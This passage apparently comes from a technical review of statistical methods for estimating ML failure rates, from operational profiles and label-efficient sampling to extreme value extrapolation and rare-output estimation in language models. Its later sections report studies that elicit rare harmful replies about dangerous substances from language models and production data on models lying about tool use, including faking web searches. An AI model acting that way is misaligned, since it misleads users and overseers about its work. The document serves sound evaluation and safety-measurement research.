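To estimate λ, the tester draws n inputs at random from real use, labels them with the correct answers and counts k failures. The estimate is k/n, with variance λ(1 − λ)/n. Twenty failures in 1,000 inputs give an estimate of 2% and an exact 95% interval from 1.2% to 3.1%. Narrower intervals require many more labels, about 9,500 to estimate a 1% failure rate to within 0.2 percentage points. If there are no failures, the sample supports only the 3/n bound above, and claiming a failure rate below that bound requires extrapolation.

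### The same failure rates under two profiles

As with the day and night images above, a classifier that reads road signs can have very different failure rates in two cities, even if its failure probability on each kind of image is the same in both.

| Kind of image | Failure probability | Share of use, city A | Share of use, city B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign | 0.1% | 80% | 60% |
| Partly hidden sign | 1% | 19% | 25% |
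| Snow-covered sign | 20% | 1% | 15% |

Weighted by share of use, the failure rate is 0.47% in city A and 3.31% in city B. The chance of reading 100 signs without an error is 62% in A and about 3% in B.

Snow-covered signs make up only 1% of images in city A but cause over 40% of the failures. If their true share were 2%, with correspondingly fewer clear signs, the failure rate would be 0.67%. A small error in the profile can therefore make the estimated failure rate badly wrong, even when all three failure probabilities are known exactly.

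Engineers can estimate a profile from logs of past inputs, which Zhao and colleagues note need no labels. They suggest updating the estimate as new inputs arrive and checking for sudden changes. Before release there are no logs, so engineers must rely on data from similar products, simulation or expert judgement. For language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention published reports of how people use chatbots. In their own experiments they set the shares in proportion to the sizes of the benchmark datasets, which they accept would be unsuitable for a real deployment.

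### Dividing the input space into cells

Zhao and colleagues apply the same weighted sum to thousands of tiny cells, partly to supply the prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference needs. Their main example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility in which a classifier labels points in a unit square. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps, each with its own assumptions.

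1. Divide the space into cells so small that all points in a cell have the same true label. Zhao and colleagues found that the closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they made the cells 0.004 wide, which gives 62,500 of them. This assumes that a gap separates the classes and that the data reveal its size. The smallest distance in a sample can't be less than the smallest distance among all possible inputs, so any sampling error makes the cells too large.
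2. Estimate each cell's share of use. Kernel density estimation places a small smooth bump on every observed point and adds the bumps together. The cell's share is the height of the resulting surface at its centre, multiplied by its area. This assumes that the points are a random sample from the operational profile, which is often false, because developers tend to collect training data with every class well represented.
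3. Estimate each cell's failure probability. A program draws random points in the cell and counts how often the classifier's answer differs from the true label. This assumes that real inputs are spread evenly within the cell. Any labelled data in the cell supply the true label. If there are none, the classifier's own majority answer serves as the truth, on the assumption that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. Cells containing points with different labels get a failure probability of 1.
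4. Multiply each cell's share by its failure probability and add the results. To calculate the variance and an upper confidence bound, Zhao and colleagues assume that all the estimates are independent. They admit that this is hard to justify, and it cannot be strictly true of the shares, which have to add up to 1.

Step 3 seems the weakest. With two classes, a classifier that beats random guessing in a cell is right more often than not, so its majority answer is correct. With ten classes, a classifier that is right 15% of the time also beats random guessing, but its most common answer may well be wrong, and the method would then treat that wrong answer as correct.

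The results suggest that this is a practical problem. For the Siemens data, the method put the failure probability at 0.49%, while the classifier's error on a separate test set was 1.8%. The figures were 0.83% and 8.0% on a second artificial dataset, with sparse data, and 0.52% and 0.79% on a third, with dense data. Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely alter the answer. But if the test points come from the operational profile, the test error is itself an unbiased estimate of λ, and the two numbers should agree. A likely explanation is that the method checks the classifier against its own answers in the empty cells, which would also explain why the gap is smallest where the data are densest.

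The upper confidence bound is below the test error too. For the Siemens data, the reported 97.5% upper bound is less than 0.001 percentage points above the estimate. The method's formula gives this bound only if the column headed "variance" holds standard deviations. If the column does hold variances, the bound would be about 0.88%, still less than half the test error.

For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a neural network to compress each image into a few numbers, 8 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 16 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), and divided that smaller space into cells. They tested only the cells that account for the most use, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. Testing them one after another would take about 20 and 43 hours. The estimated failure probabilities were 3.7% and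 23.4%, against test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%. The estimates are higher because the classifier often misclassifies images after small random changes. Whether such altered images count as realistic inputs depends on the assumption about how inputs are spread within a cell.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead test a random sample of small neighbourhoods around collected images and weight each one by its estimated share of use. If the collected images already follow the operational profile, this seems to count common kinds of image twice, because they are sampled more often and also weighted more heavily. They applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects and a physical wheeled robot that recognises five road signs. Adversarial training, which uses inputs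 altered to fool the model, lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater vehicle. On the wheeled robot it cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make a system less reliable.

### Getting by with fewer labels

Labels are often the main expense. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, give the example of a hospital that wants to check a tumour classifier on its own patients' scans, where labelling a scan may require a biopsy. They looked for ways to estimate accuracy with fewer labels than a simple random sample needs.

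Sorting inputs by the classifier's confidence and labeling more of the doubtful ones can make the estimate more precise. Li and colleagues split the inputs into the most confident 80%, the next 10% and the last 10%, and gave these groups 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels. The overall estimate weights each group's accuracy by its share of inputs, so the extra labels in the less confident groups do not bias it. If the groups' failure rates were 0.5%, 5% and 30%, 200 labels would give a standard error of 1.06 percentage points, compared with 1.37 for a simple random sample of the same size.

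On MNIST, this method's variance was 20% to 38% of that of simple random sampling. Li and colleagues then trained classifiers on data with the labels of two digits swapped, so the classifiers learned to confuse them. The variance rose to between 2.9 and 3.8 times that of simple random sampling. This is about what one should expect if confidence is unrelated to correctness, since the ratio is then 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25. The method works best when the classifier suits its environment, but testers usually want an operational test because they doubt that the classifier does.

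Li and colleagues' preferred method selects test inputs using the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, which the network combines to make its prediction. It starts with 30 random inputs and adds five at a time, each time choosing from 300 random groups the one that brings the sample's distribution of these outputs closest to the whole pool's. The estimate is the share of labelled inputs that the model got right. Across 20 experiments on MNIST, steering angles for a self-driving car, and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), the estimate's variance was 38% to 71% of the variance under random sampling. The method also worked in experiments where the pool differed from the training data, with partly covered camera views, altered lighting or reduced resolution.

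*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method designed to include as many failures as possible in the labelled sample, because developers can learn from them. DeepEST favours inputs that seem likely to fail, then corrects the estimate by giving less weight to inputs that were more likely to be selected. An input with 20 times the usual chance of selection counts one-twentieth as much. DeepEST chooses the next input by a score 80% of the time and at random otherwise. The score can be low confidence, distance from the training data, or a combination.

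They tested it on five pairs of model and dataset, with 200 labels per sample and 30 repetitions.

| Model and dataset | True accuracy | Failures found: random sampling | Failures found: confidence score | Failures found: combined score | Squared error relative to random: confidence | Squared error relative to random: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
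| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

On every pair, the confidence score found the most failures but estimated accuracy less well than simple random sampling. The combined score gave a better estimate on three of the five pairs. The abstract's claim of 5 to 30 times more failures than existing methods is true of the confidence score on the three most accurate models. On the other two, the confidence score found only two to three times as many as random sampling.

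When a model is accurate, a small random sample can contain no failures. This happened in 18 of 30 small samples for the CN5 model, giving an estimated accuracy of 100%. Guerriero and colleagues also found that the hidden-layer method's estimates for the least accurate model began to drift from the true value between 200 and 800 labels. Li and colleagues' method selects the best-matching groups, so there are no known selection probabilities to guarantee unbiased estimates, although they describe the estimates as unbiased.

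Later work extends this approach. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) also uses the labelled inputs to improve the model. The tester then needs a new estimate for the improved version. *DeepSample* (2024) compares five new sampling techniques with three existing ones, for both classification and regression.

### Sets of questions for language models

A language model's benchmark score averages over many kinds of question, and there may be few questions of any one kind. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues handle this with a hierarchical model, which treats related kinds of question as partly informative about each other. Each kind has its own success probability θ, and the θs within a domain such as coding come from a shared Beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν. If the model gets C of N questions right, the estimate of θ for given μ and ν is

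(C + μν)/(N + ν).

With μ = 0.8 and ν = 30, a score of 5 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.73, and a score of 500 out of 1,000 gives 0.51. The fewer questions a set has, the more its estimate depends on the rest of the domain. The overall success probability p is the average of the θs, weighted by their shares of use.

If the chance p of getting each task right is known, the chance of getting the next n tasks right is p^n. When p is uncertain, the analyst has to average p^n over the posterior distribution of p. For example, 9 right answers out of 10 and a uniform prior give an average p of 0.83. Raising that to the tenth power gives a 16% chance of ten successes in a row, but averaging p^10 over the posterior gives the correct figure, 26%.

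The formula also assumes that every task is drawn independently from the whole mix. Suppose a model succeeds on 99% of coding tasks and 81% of legal ones, with equal numbers of each. A user who sends ten tasks drawn at random from the mix has a 35% chance of ten successes. If half the users send only coding tasks and half send only legal ones, the average user's chance is 51%, although the overall success rate is still 90%.

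The method is called "imprecise" because the assessor gives ranges for the prior's parameters and reports the resulting range of answers. With three heads in ten coin tosses, and any Beta prior whose two parameters are between 1 and 3, the estimated chance of heads is anywhere from 0.29 to 0.43. Conservative Bayesian inference does not restrict the prior's shape in this way, so its worst case can be much worse. The ranges need some care, because they can allow values outside the belief they are meant to express. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues express the belief that the success rate is between 80% and 90% with a parameter a between 8 and 18 and a parameter b between 2 and 4, where the expected success rate is a/(a + b). Those ranges also allow 8/12, or 67%.

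They tested four language models on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a short passage) and 55% on RACE-H (school reading comprehension). If the share of RACE-H questions in a mix of the two rose from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's success rate would fall from 87% to 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, so its success rate would fall only from 89% to 85%. The GPT-4o result is uncertain because the paper's plots place GPT-4o above Claude Haiku 3.5 on RACE-H, but its table of scores gives Haiku 86%, well above GPT-4o's 55%.

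The paper also compares the methods on simulated data with a known overall success probability of 0.586. With 100 to 1,000 questions of each kind, every method's estimate was within 0.017 of the true value, and simple models that treated each kind separately did about as well as the hierarchical ones. With ten times as many questions, some of the published results are impossible. For example, one range of medians for the new method, 0.578 to 0.580, lies below the method's own 90% interval, 0.583 to 0.602. The table reporting these results therefore can't show which method is more accurate.

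### Related questions

All of these intervals treat the test answers as independent once the success probabilities are fixed. Benchmarks often break this assumption, for instance by including several questions about one passage. If a model misinterprets the passage, it may get all of them wrong.

If each group has m questions and the correlation between answers in a group is ρ, the variance of the score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the answers were independent. With four questions per passage and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so 1,000 questions give the same precision as 400 independent ones. A score of 80% would have a standard error of 2.0 percentage points instead of 1.3.

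In a report from the AI company Anthropic, summarised by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, Miller recommends clustered standard errors for this problem. These add up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them, so the interval widens when answers in a group tend to be wrong together. The hierarchical model handles a different dependence, where skill at Python is evidence of skill at C++. It would account for shared passages only if the analyst treated each passage as a separate kind of question.

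Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues examined one source of dependence, a conversation in which the model can see its earlier questions and answers. They ran 300 BoolQ questions in a single session, and the retained text reached about 200 kilobytes. To represent the dependence, they raised the BoolQ success probability from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945, and their conclusions shifted smoothly. This shows the effect of changing the average, but it doesn't test whether failures cluster, which could make the interval much too narrow without changing the average. They restrict the method to separate tasks in fresh sessions and say that AI agents, whose steps depend on one another, need a different model.

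### Held-out data and later use

Both Li and colleagues and Guerriero and colleagues knew the right answer for every input in their pools, so they could compare each estimate with the true accuracy. This is a good test of sampling error, but it cannot show whether the pool resembles the inputs the system will receive in later use, because the sample and the true accuracy come from the same pool. The artificial changes in Li and colleagues' experiments made the pool differ from the training data, not from the inputs in later use. The cell method has weaker support, because its estimates disagree with test error even on artificial data.

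None of these experiments compared an estimate with failures recorded after release. A company with logs could do this by labelling random samples from two consecutive months and checking whether the failure rates agree. With 1,000 labels in each month, this check would usually detect a rise from 2% to 4% but miss a rise from 2% to 2.5%. Models can also decay slowly, so one comparison would not show how long an estimate stays valid.

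## Extrapolation to failures too rare to appear in a test

A tester who finds no failures in 1,000 inputs knows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The tester can learn more by recording how close each input came to a failure. A car that stops 20 centimetres from a pedestrian avoids a collision, as does one that stops 20 metres away, but frequent 20-centimetre stops suggest that a collision is more likely. Testers can use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to estimate the frequency of failures from near-failures.

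### How the largest values behave

Suppose a score rises as a system gets closer to failure, and an analyst keeps only the scores above a high threshold. As *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains, under weak conditions the amounts by which they exceed it approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, much as averages approximately follow a normal distribution. The chance that a score above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is

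(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ = 0, this becomes exp(−y/σ), and each tenfold increase in the number of observations raises the typical maximum by the same amount, about 2.3σ. When ξ is positive, the steps get larger. When it is negative, they shrink, and the scores have a ceiling.

Extrapolation depends heavily on the shape ξ. A common score for traffic is time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. It reaches zero in a collision. Suppose the threshold is one second, σ is 0.2 seconds and a road has 500 encounters a year below the threshold. The formula predicts 16 collisions a year if ξ = 0.2, about 3 if ξ = 0, one every two years if ξ = −0.1, and none if ξ = −0.2. With 50 near misses to fit, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so one could hardly distinguish between these cases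 from the data.

The method also assumes that the observations are independent, so analysts usually keep only the worst moment of each encounter. It assumes that the tail is smooth, meaning that the same curve continues from the threshold to the point of failure. Analysts can confirm this from the data only up to the largest observed score. The method also assumes that the scores come from the same distribution in the test and in use.

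### Near misses and collisions

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so using them could shorten the very long test distances that a failure-free record requires. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied extreme value theory to the safety validation of self-driving cars in 2017. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists their papers, including a comparison of measures of collision threat and a 2022 proposal for monitoring a fleet in service. The choice of measure matters because each one overlooks some dangers. For example, the time to collision is infinite for a car driving two metres behind a lorry at the same speed.

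*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Anis and colleagues, 2026) estimates crash risk on six networks of main roads from near misses that self-driving cars recorded in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Instead of the threshold method, it uses block maxima, which divides the record into blocks and fits a curve to the most extreme value from each. The estimates describe the risk on stretches of road, not the collision rate of the cars' own software.

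Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, checked predictions against real crashes, though for ordinary traffic. They simulated the morning peak hour at five junctions in Leeds, five times each, with two models of driver behaviour. They then fitted a generalized Pareto tail to the near misses and compared the predicted crash frequencies with police records for 2021 to 2023. Near misses from a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic gave predictions in line with the records, but those from a standard rule-based model, which the researchers had not calibrated to the junctions, gave no meaningful prediction.

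This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because crashes at a single junction are rare. A junction with three crashes in three years has a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.9 crashes a year, and many wrong predictions would fall inside it. Liu and colleagues also counted crashes in the trained simulator, but these predicted the real crash frequency poorly. The simulator apparently produced realistic near misses but unrealistic crashes.

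None of these studies compares a predicted collision rate for a self-driving fleet with that fleet's later collisions. Until someone does, the method's accuracy for self-driving cars can only be inferred from human traffic.

### The worst response over many queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. A model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe to a tester who asks once. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.

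If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries with a score above ψ, the fitted relation is

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the score that one query in n exceeds, −(log n + b)/a. This model is the generalized Pareto tail with ξ fixed at 0, applied to ψ. They expect a straight line by analogy with how a language model's training loss falls as computing power grows, so the line is a plausible guess that needs checking on data.

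In terms of p, the relation means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose that, on the line fitted to 1,000 test queries, p exceeds 10^−10 for one query in 100 and 10^−8 for one in 1,000. The exponent is multiplied by 0.8, so for one query in 10,000 p should exceed 10^−6.4, and for one in a million it should exceed 10^−4.1, or about 1 in 12,500.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, an extrapolation of one to three orders of magnitude.

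The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler forecast that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was off by a factor of about 235. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the typical error from about 100-fold to about 20-fold. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that share and the average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler forecast.

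Errors were much smaller when the probabilities were larger. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

All the "deployment" queries in these experiments came from the same generator as the test queries, so the results show how well the line extrapolates to more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of query changes, and they note that real adversaries adapt.

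### Estimating the probability of a rare output

A tester can also look for rare failures directly with importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then divides the weight of each failure by how many times likelier its input was there than in real use. DeepEST makes the same correction. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two importance sampling methods with two activation extrapolation methods, which fit a distribution to the model's internal values and use it to calculate how often the rare output would occur.

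Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial input distributions in which each token (a word or part of a word) is drawn independently. Each method had to estimate how often the model would rank a given token highest, for tokens with true probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and could run the model 65,536 times. To get the true values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion output would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so the rarest "true" values are rough.

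Both importance sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods. One extrapolation method, which treats the gap between the target token's score and the top score as normally distributed, was barely better than guessing a constant. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's final internal state into two parts, assumes that they are independent, and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Quadratic Logit Decomposition may still be useful when nobody can find an input that triggers the output, because importance sampling needs one.

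Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined this comparison. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate, because the two parts are uncorrelated but not independent. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu's own method sets a series of easier thresholds leading up to the rare output and multiplies the conditional probabilities of reaching each one from the last. It did better than the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models when over- and underestimates counted about equally. Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better when underestimates counted for much more, so the best choice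 depends on what the estimate is for.

The same stepwise idea works without access to a model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. A formula generated their prompts by picking tokens near random points, and they warn against treating the results as rates in deployment.

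*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's answers to a fixed query vary between random samples. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random attempts. Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities by altering the model's internal state to make it less safe, sampling from the altered version and reweighting the answers to correct for the change. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Rewording a request could greatly change the estimated probability, in one case from about 1 in a million to 19% for the model Phi-4.

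They then used the estimates from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts matched well. This is a much easier test than the one Jones and colleagues used. The unseen set was only 2.3 times as large, and since each request had 25 rewordings split at random, nearly every unseen rewording had another version of the same request in the 30% sample.

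### Estimates checked against production traffic

A developer can also compare its pre-release estimates with what happens after release. OpenAI published the most detailed comparison in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it instead. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader scored real conversations with the new model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

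For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the production results. The table gives some of these forecasts in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate for previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
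| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half, the forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly in 12. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, was correct in 7.

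A baseline that assumed GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 was harder to beat. The forecasts had a lower error than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but their average error was no lower, so the results did not support the study's main preregistered hypothesis (p = 0.66). The forecasts filed before the release did no better (p = 0.64). Forecasting helped most where behaviour changed a lot, as with lying about tools.

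The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues forecast that the rate would fall, but it tripled, so their forecast was 21 times too low. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations, where any difference from production must come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and without that source the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This suggests that better engineering could fix much of the problem.

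The agreement does not rule out failures that the grader cannot recognise, because the same grader scored both sets of replies and would miss them in both. Misbehaviour rates also typically varied more within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A forecast of one constant rate may therefore be wrong for particular weeks even if it is right on average.

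Williams and colleagues estimated these low rates by counting, so their comparison with production does not yet test the kind of extrapolation Jones and colleagues propose. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling for such cases in future.

### When rare failures have a different cause

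Every extrapolation here assumes that rare failures are more extreme versions of common near-failures. A self-driving car's near misses might mostly come from braking late for vehicles it has detected. If it also fails to detect an overturned lorry, it will not brake at all, and no number of recorded late stops will help estimate how often that happens.

The same thing can happen with queries. In the worked example above, the line predicted that the worst of a million queries would succeed about once in 12,500 attempts. Suppose that one query in 50,000 uses an unusual format that the model's safety training did not cover, and that such queries succeed half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of them, so the line would look just as good, but a million queries in use would contain about 20.

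Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

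The forecast can be wrong for several reasons. Random variation in the top few scores tends to make the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates only 34% of the time. Curvature in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. A rare kind of input that is missing from the test lowers the forecast, and a better forecasting formula can't fix this if the common inputs carry little information about the rare ones.

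Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself until the straight-line forecast becomes accurate. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret and in a simulated maze with rare traps. The training needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare kinds, so it presumably does little for a kind of input that nobody has collected.

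Importance sampling avoids the assumption in principle because it counts real failures. In practice, if it samples the wrong regions, it finds only familiar failures, and its estimates may agree closely even though they are all too low.

Testers can sample separately from any kind of input they can name, such as a particular language or road type. For a kind they haven't thought of, the failure-free bound still applies to its frequency. If a random sample of 1,000 queries contains none of that kind, the kind could still make up 0.3% of use, and the test scores don't show how the model would answer those queries.

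## Laboratory and simulator experiments: attacks, injected errors and redundant models

Researchers can also study rare failures by causing them in a laboratory or simulator. They can attack a classifier or corrupt a sensor's data, collect hundreds of failures in an afternoon and know what caused each one. Hardware engineers similarly run components hot until they break, then use a formula to convert the results into failure rates in normal use. Learned systems have no established formula of this kind, so these experiments are better evidence about how failures arise than about how often they happen in service.

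### Attacked classifiers

Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, fitted software reliability growth models to an image classifier that they repeatedly attacked and retrained. Zheng and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Train a neural network on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images until it reaches a set accuracy, such as 70%.
2. Alter images from the other 10,000 with two kinds of attack. The Fast Gradient Sign Method changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error. Projected Gradient Descent makes many smaller changes of this sort and keeps the total within a limit. The size of the change, ε, is a random number between 0 and 1.
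3. Mix the altered images with clean ones, run the classifier and count its mistakes.
4. Retrain the network on the mixture and repeat, for example for 30 rounds.

A "failure" here is one misclassified image, and "time" is the round number. A second dataset records when failures occurred within a run, using each image's position in the list as the time, so shuffling the images would change the failure times. *Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning* (Faddi, 2023) describes the whole procedure as a game in which the attacker maximises failures and the trainer minimises them.

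The growth model gives the expected number of failures up to round t. Zheng and colleagues write it as a sum over rounds, which simplifies to

m(t) = ω[1 − (1 − h(1))^g(1) × (1 − h(2))^g(2) × … × (1 − h(t))^g(t)].

The parameter ω is the total number of failures that endless testing would reveal. The baseline hazard h(s) is the chance that a failure not yet seen appears in round s. The multiplier g(s) is exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …), where the x's are covariates for that round, such as the noise level or the share of altered images that came from each attack. If h is constant and every g equals 1, the model gives the Goel-Okumoto curve at whole-numbered rounds.

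With ω = 1,000, h = 0.1 and no covariates, the model predicts 100 failures in the first round and 90 in the second. If more noise in the first round raises g to 2, the model predicts 190 failures in that round, which leaves 810 in the pool, and 81 in the second. A strong attack therefore leaves fewer failures for later rounds. This makes sense for ordinary software. *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation* applies covariates to the activities of people searching for security holes, and a busy week of searching does leave fewer holes to find. It is less clear why a noisier set of images should leave fewer mistakes for the classifier to make.

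Faddi and colleagues tested six hazard functions, adding covariates one at a time according to how much each one helped. They fitted each model to 90% of the data and predicted the other 10%. Models with covariates described the misclassifications more accurately than models without them. The two best models used a discrete Weibull hazard and a truncated logistic hazard.

This is some evidence that the covariates matter, but the test is fairly easy. Ten percent of the data is only three of the 30 rounds. The experimenters also knew the noise level in those rounds because they had set it, whereas someone predicting failures in service would first have to predict what attackers will do. According to Zheng and colleagues, the candidate covariates were all the recorded variables except the failure count and test accuracy. These include the F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances false alarms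 against misses) and the loss on the same attacked images. If the selection procedure picked either, the model was using one measure of the mistakes to predict another.

### Is retraining a repair?

The growth model assumes a fixed number of failures, each of which appears once and then goes away. The experiment resembled this in that accuracy fell under attack at first, then recovered and improved as retraining continued. Faddi and colleagues tracked accuracy separately with a regression they call a resilience model, which predicts its change from one round to the next. The version with interactions between covariates worked best.

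The assumption of a finite stock of failures is harder to defend. If the classifier misreads the same photograph in five rounds, that counts as five failures. If it settles at 500 mistakes per round, the cumulative total keeps rising in a straight line, whereas m(t) must level off at ω. Over 30 rounds a large enough ω will fit either pattern, but the fitted value would not be the number of mistakes left to find.

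Retraining on an attack may also teach the network to resist that attack and little else. An experimenter could check this by leaving a third kind of attack out of the retraining and seeing whether failures on it also fall.

The definition of failure is also a problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the Fast Gradient Sign Method with ε = 1 turns nearly every colour value into a 0 or a 1 and erases the original picture. A person could not name the object either, so it is odd to say that the classifier failed to meet its specification. Research on robustness to attacks typically limits ε on CIFAR-10 to about 0.03. Zheng and colleagues' data separate scenarios by range of ε, so an analyst could fit only the small-ε scenarios.

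### Errors that cause other errors

A self-driving car processes sensor data in stages. One module detects objects in the camera image (2-D detection), another detects them in the laser scan (3-D detection), and a localisation module combines the two to locate each object. A missed detection can therefore cause a localisation error a moment later. An ordinary Poisson model fitted to each module's error log does not account for this dependence.

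Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, treat a module's error rate as the sum of its own rate and a contribution from errors in the previous stage. They developed the model in steps, with a 2022 version for one module per stage and a 2024 version that allows several. For localisation, the rate at time t is

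λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ αβ exp(−β(t − tⱼ)),

where the sum covers every earlier detection error, at times tⱼ. Each detection error raises the localisation error rate by αβ, and the increase then dies away at speed β. In total, one detection error causes α localisation errors on average. (In the general model, α and β can differ between the two detectors, and the paper writes the jump as a single parameter.)

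In the numerical test, λ₀ is 0.5 per unit of time, α and β are both 0.3, and each detector makes 0.2 errors per unit of time. The long-run rate of localisation errors is then 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. About 19% of localisation errors come from the detectors, and improving the localisation module alone could not remove them.

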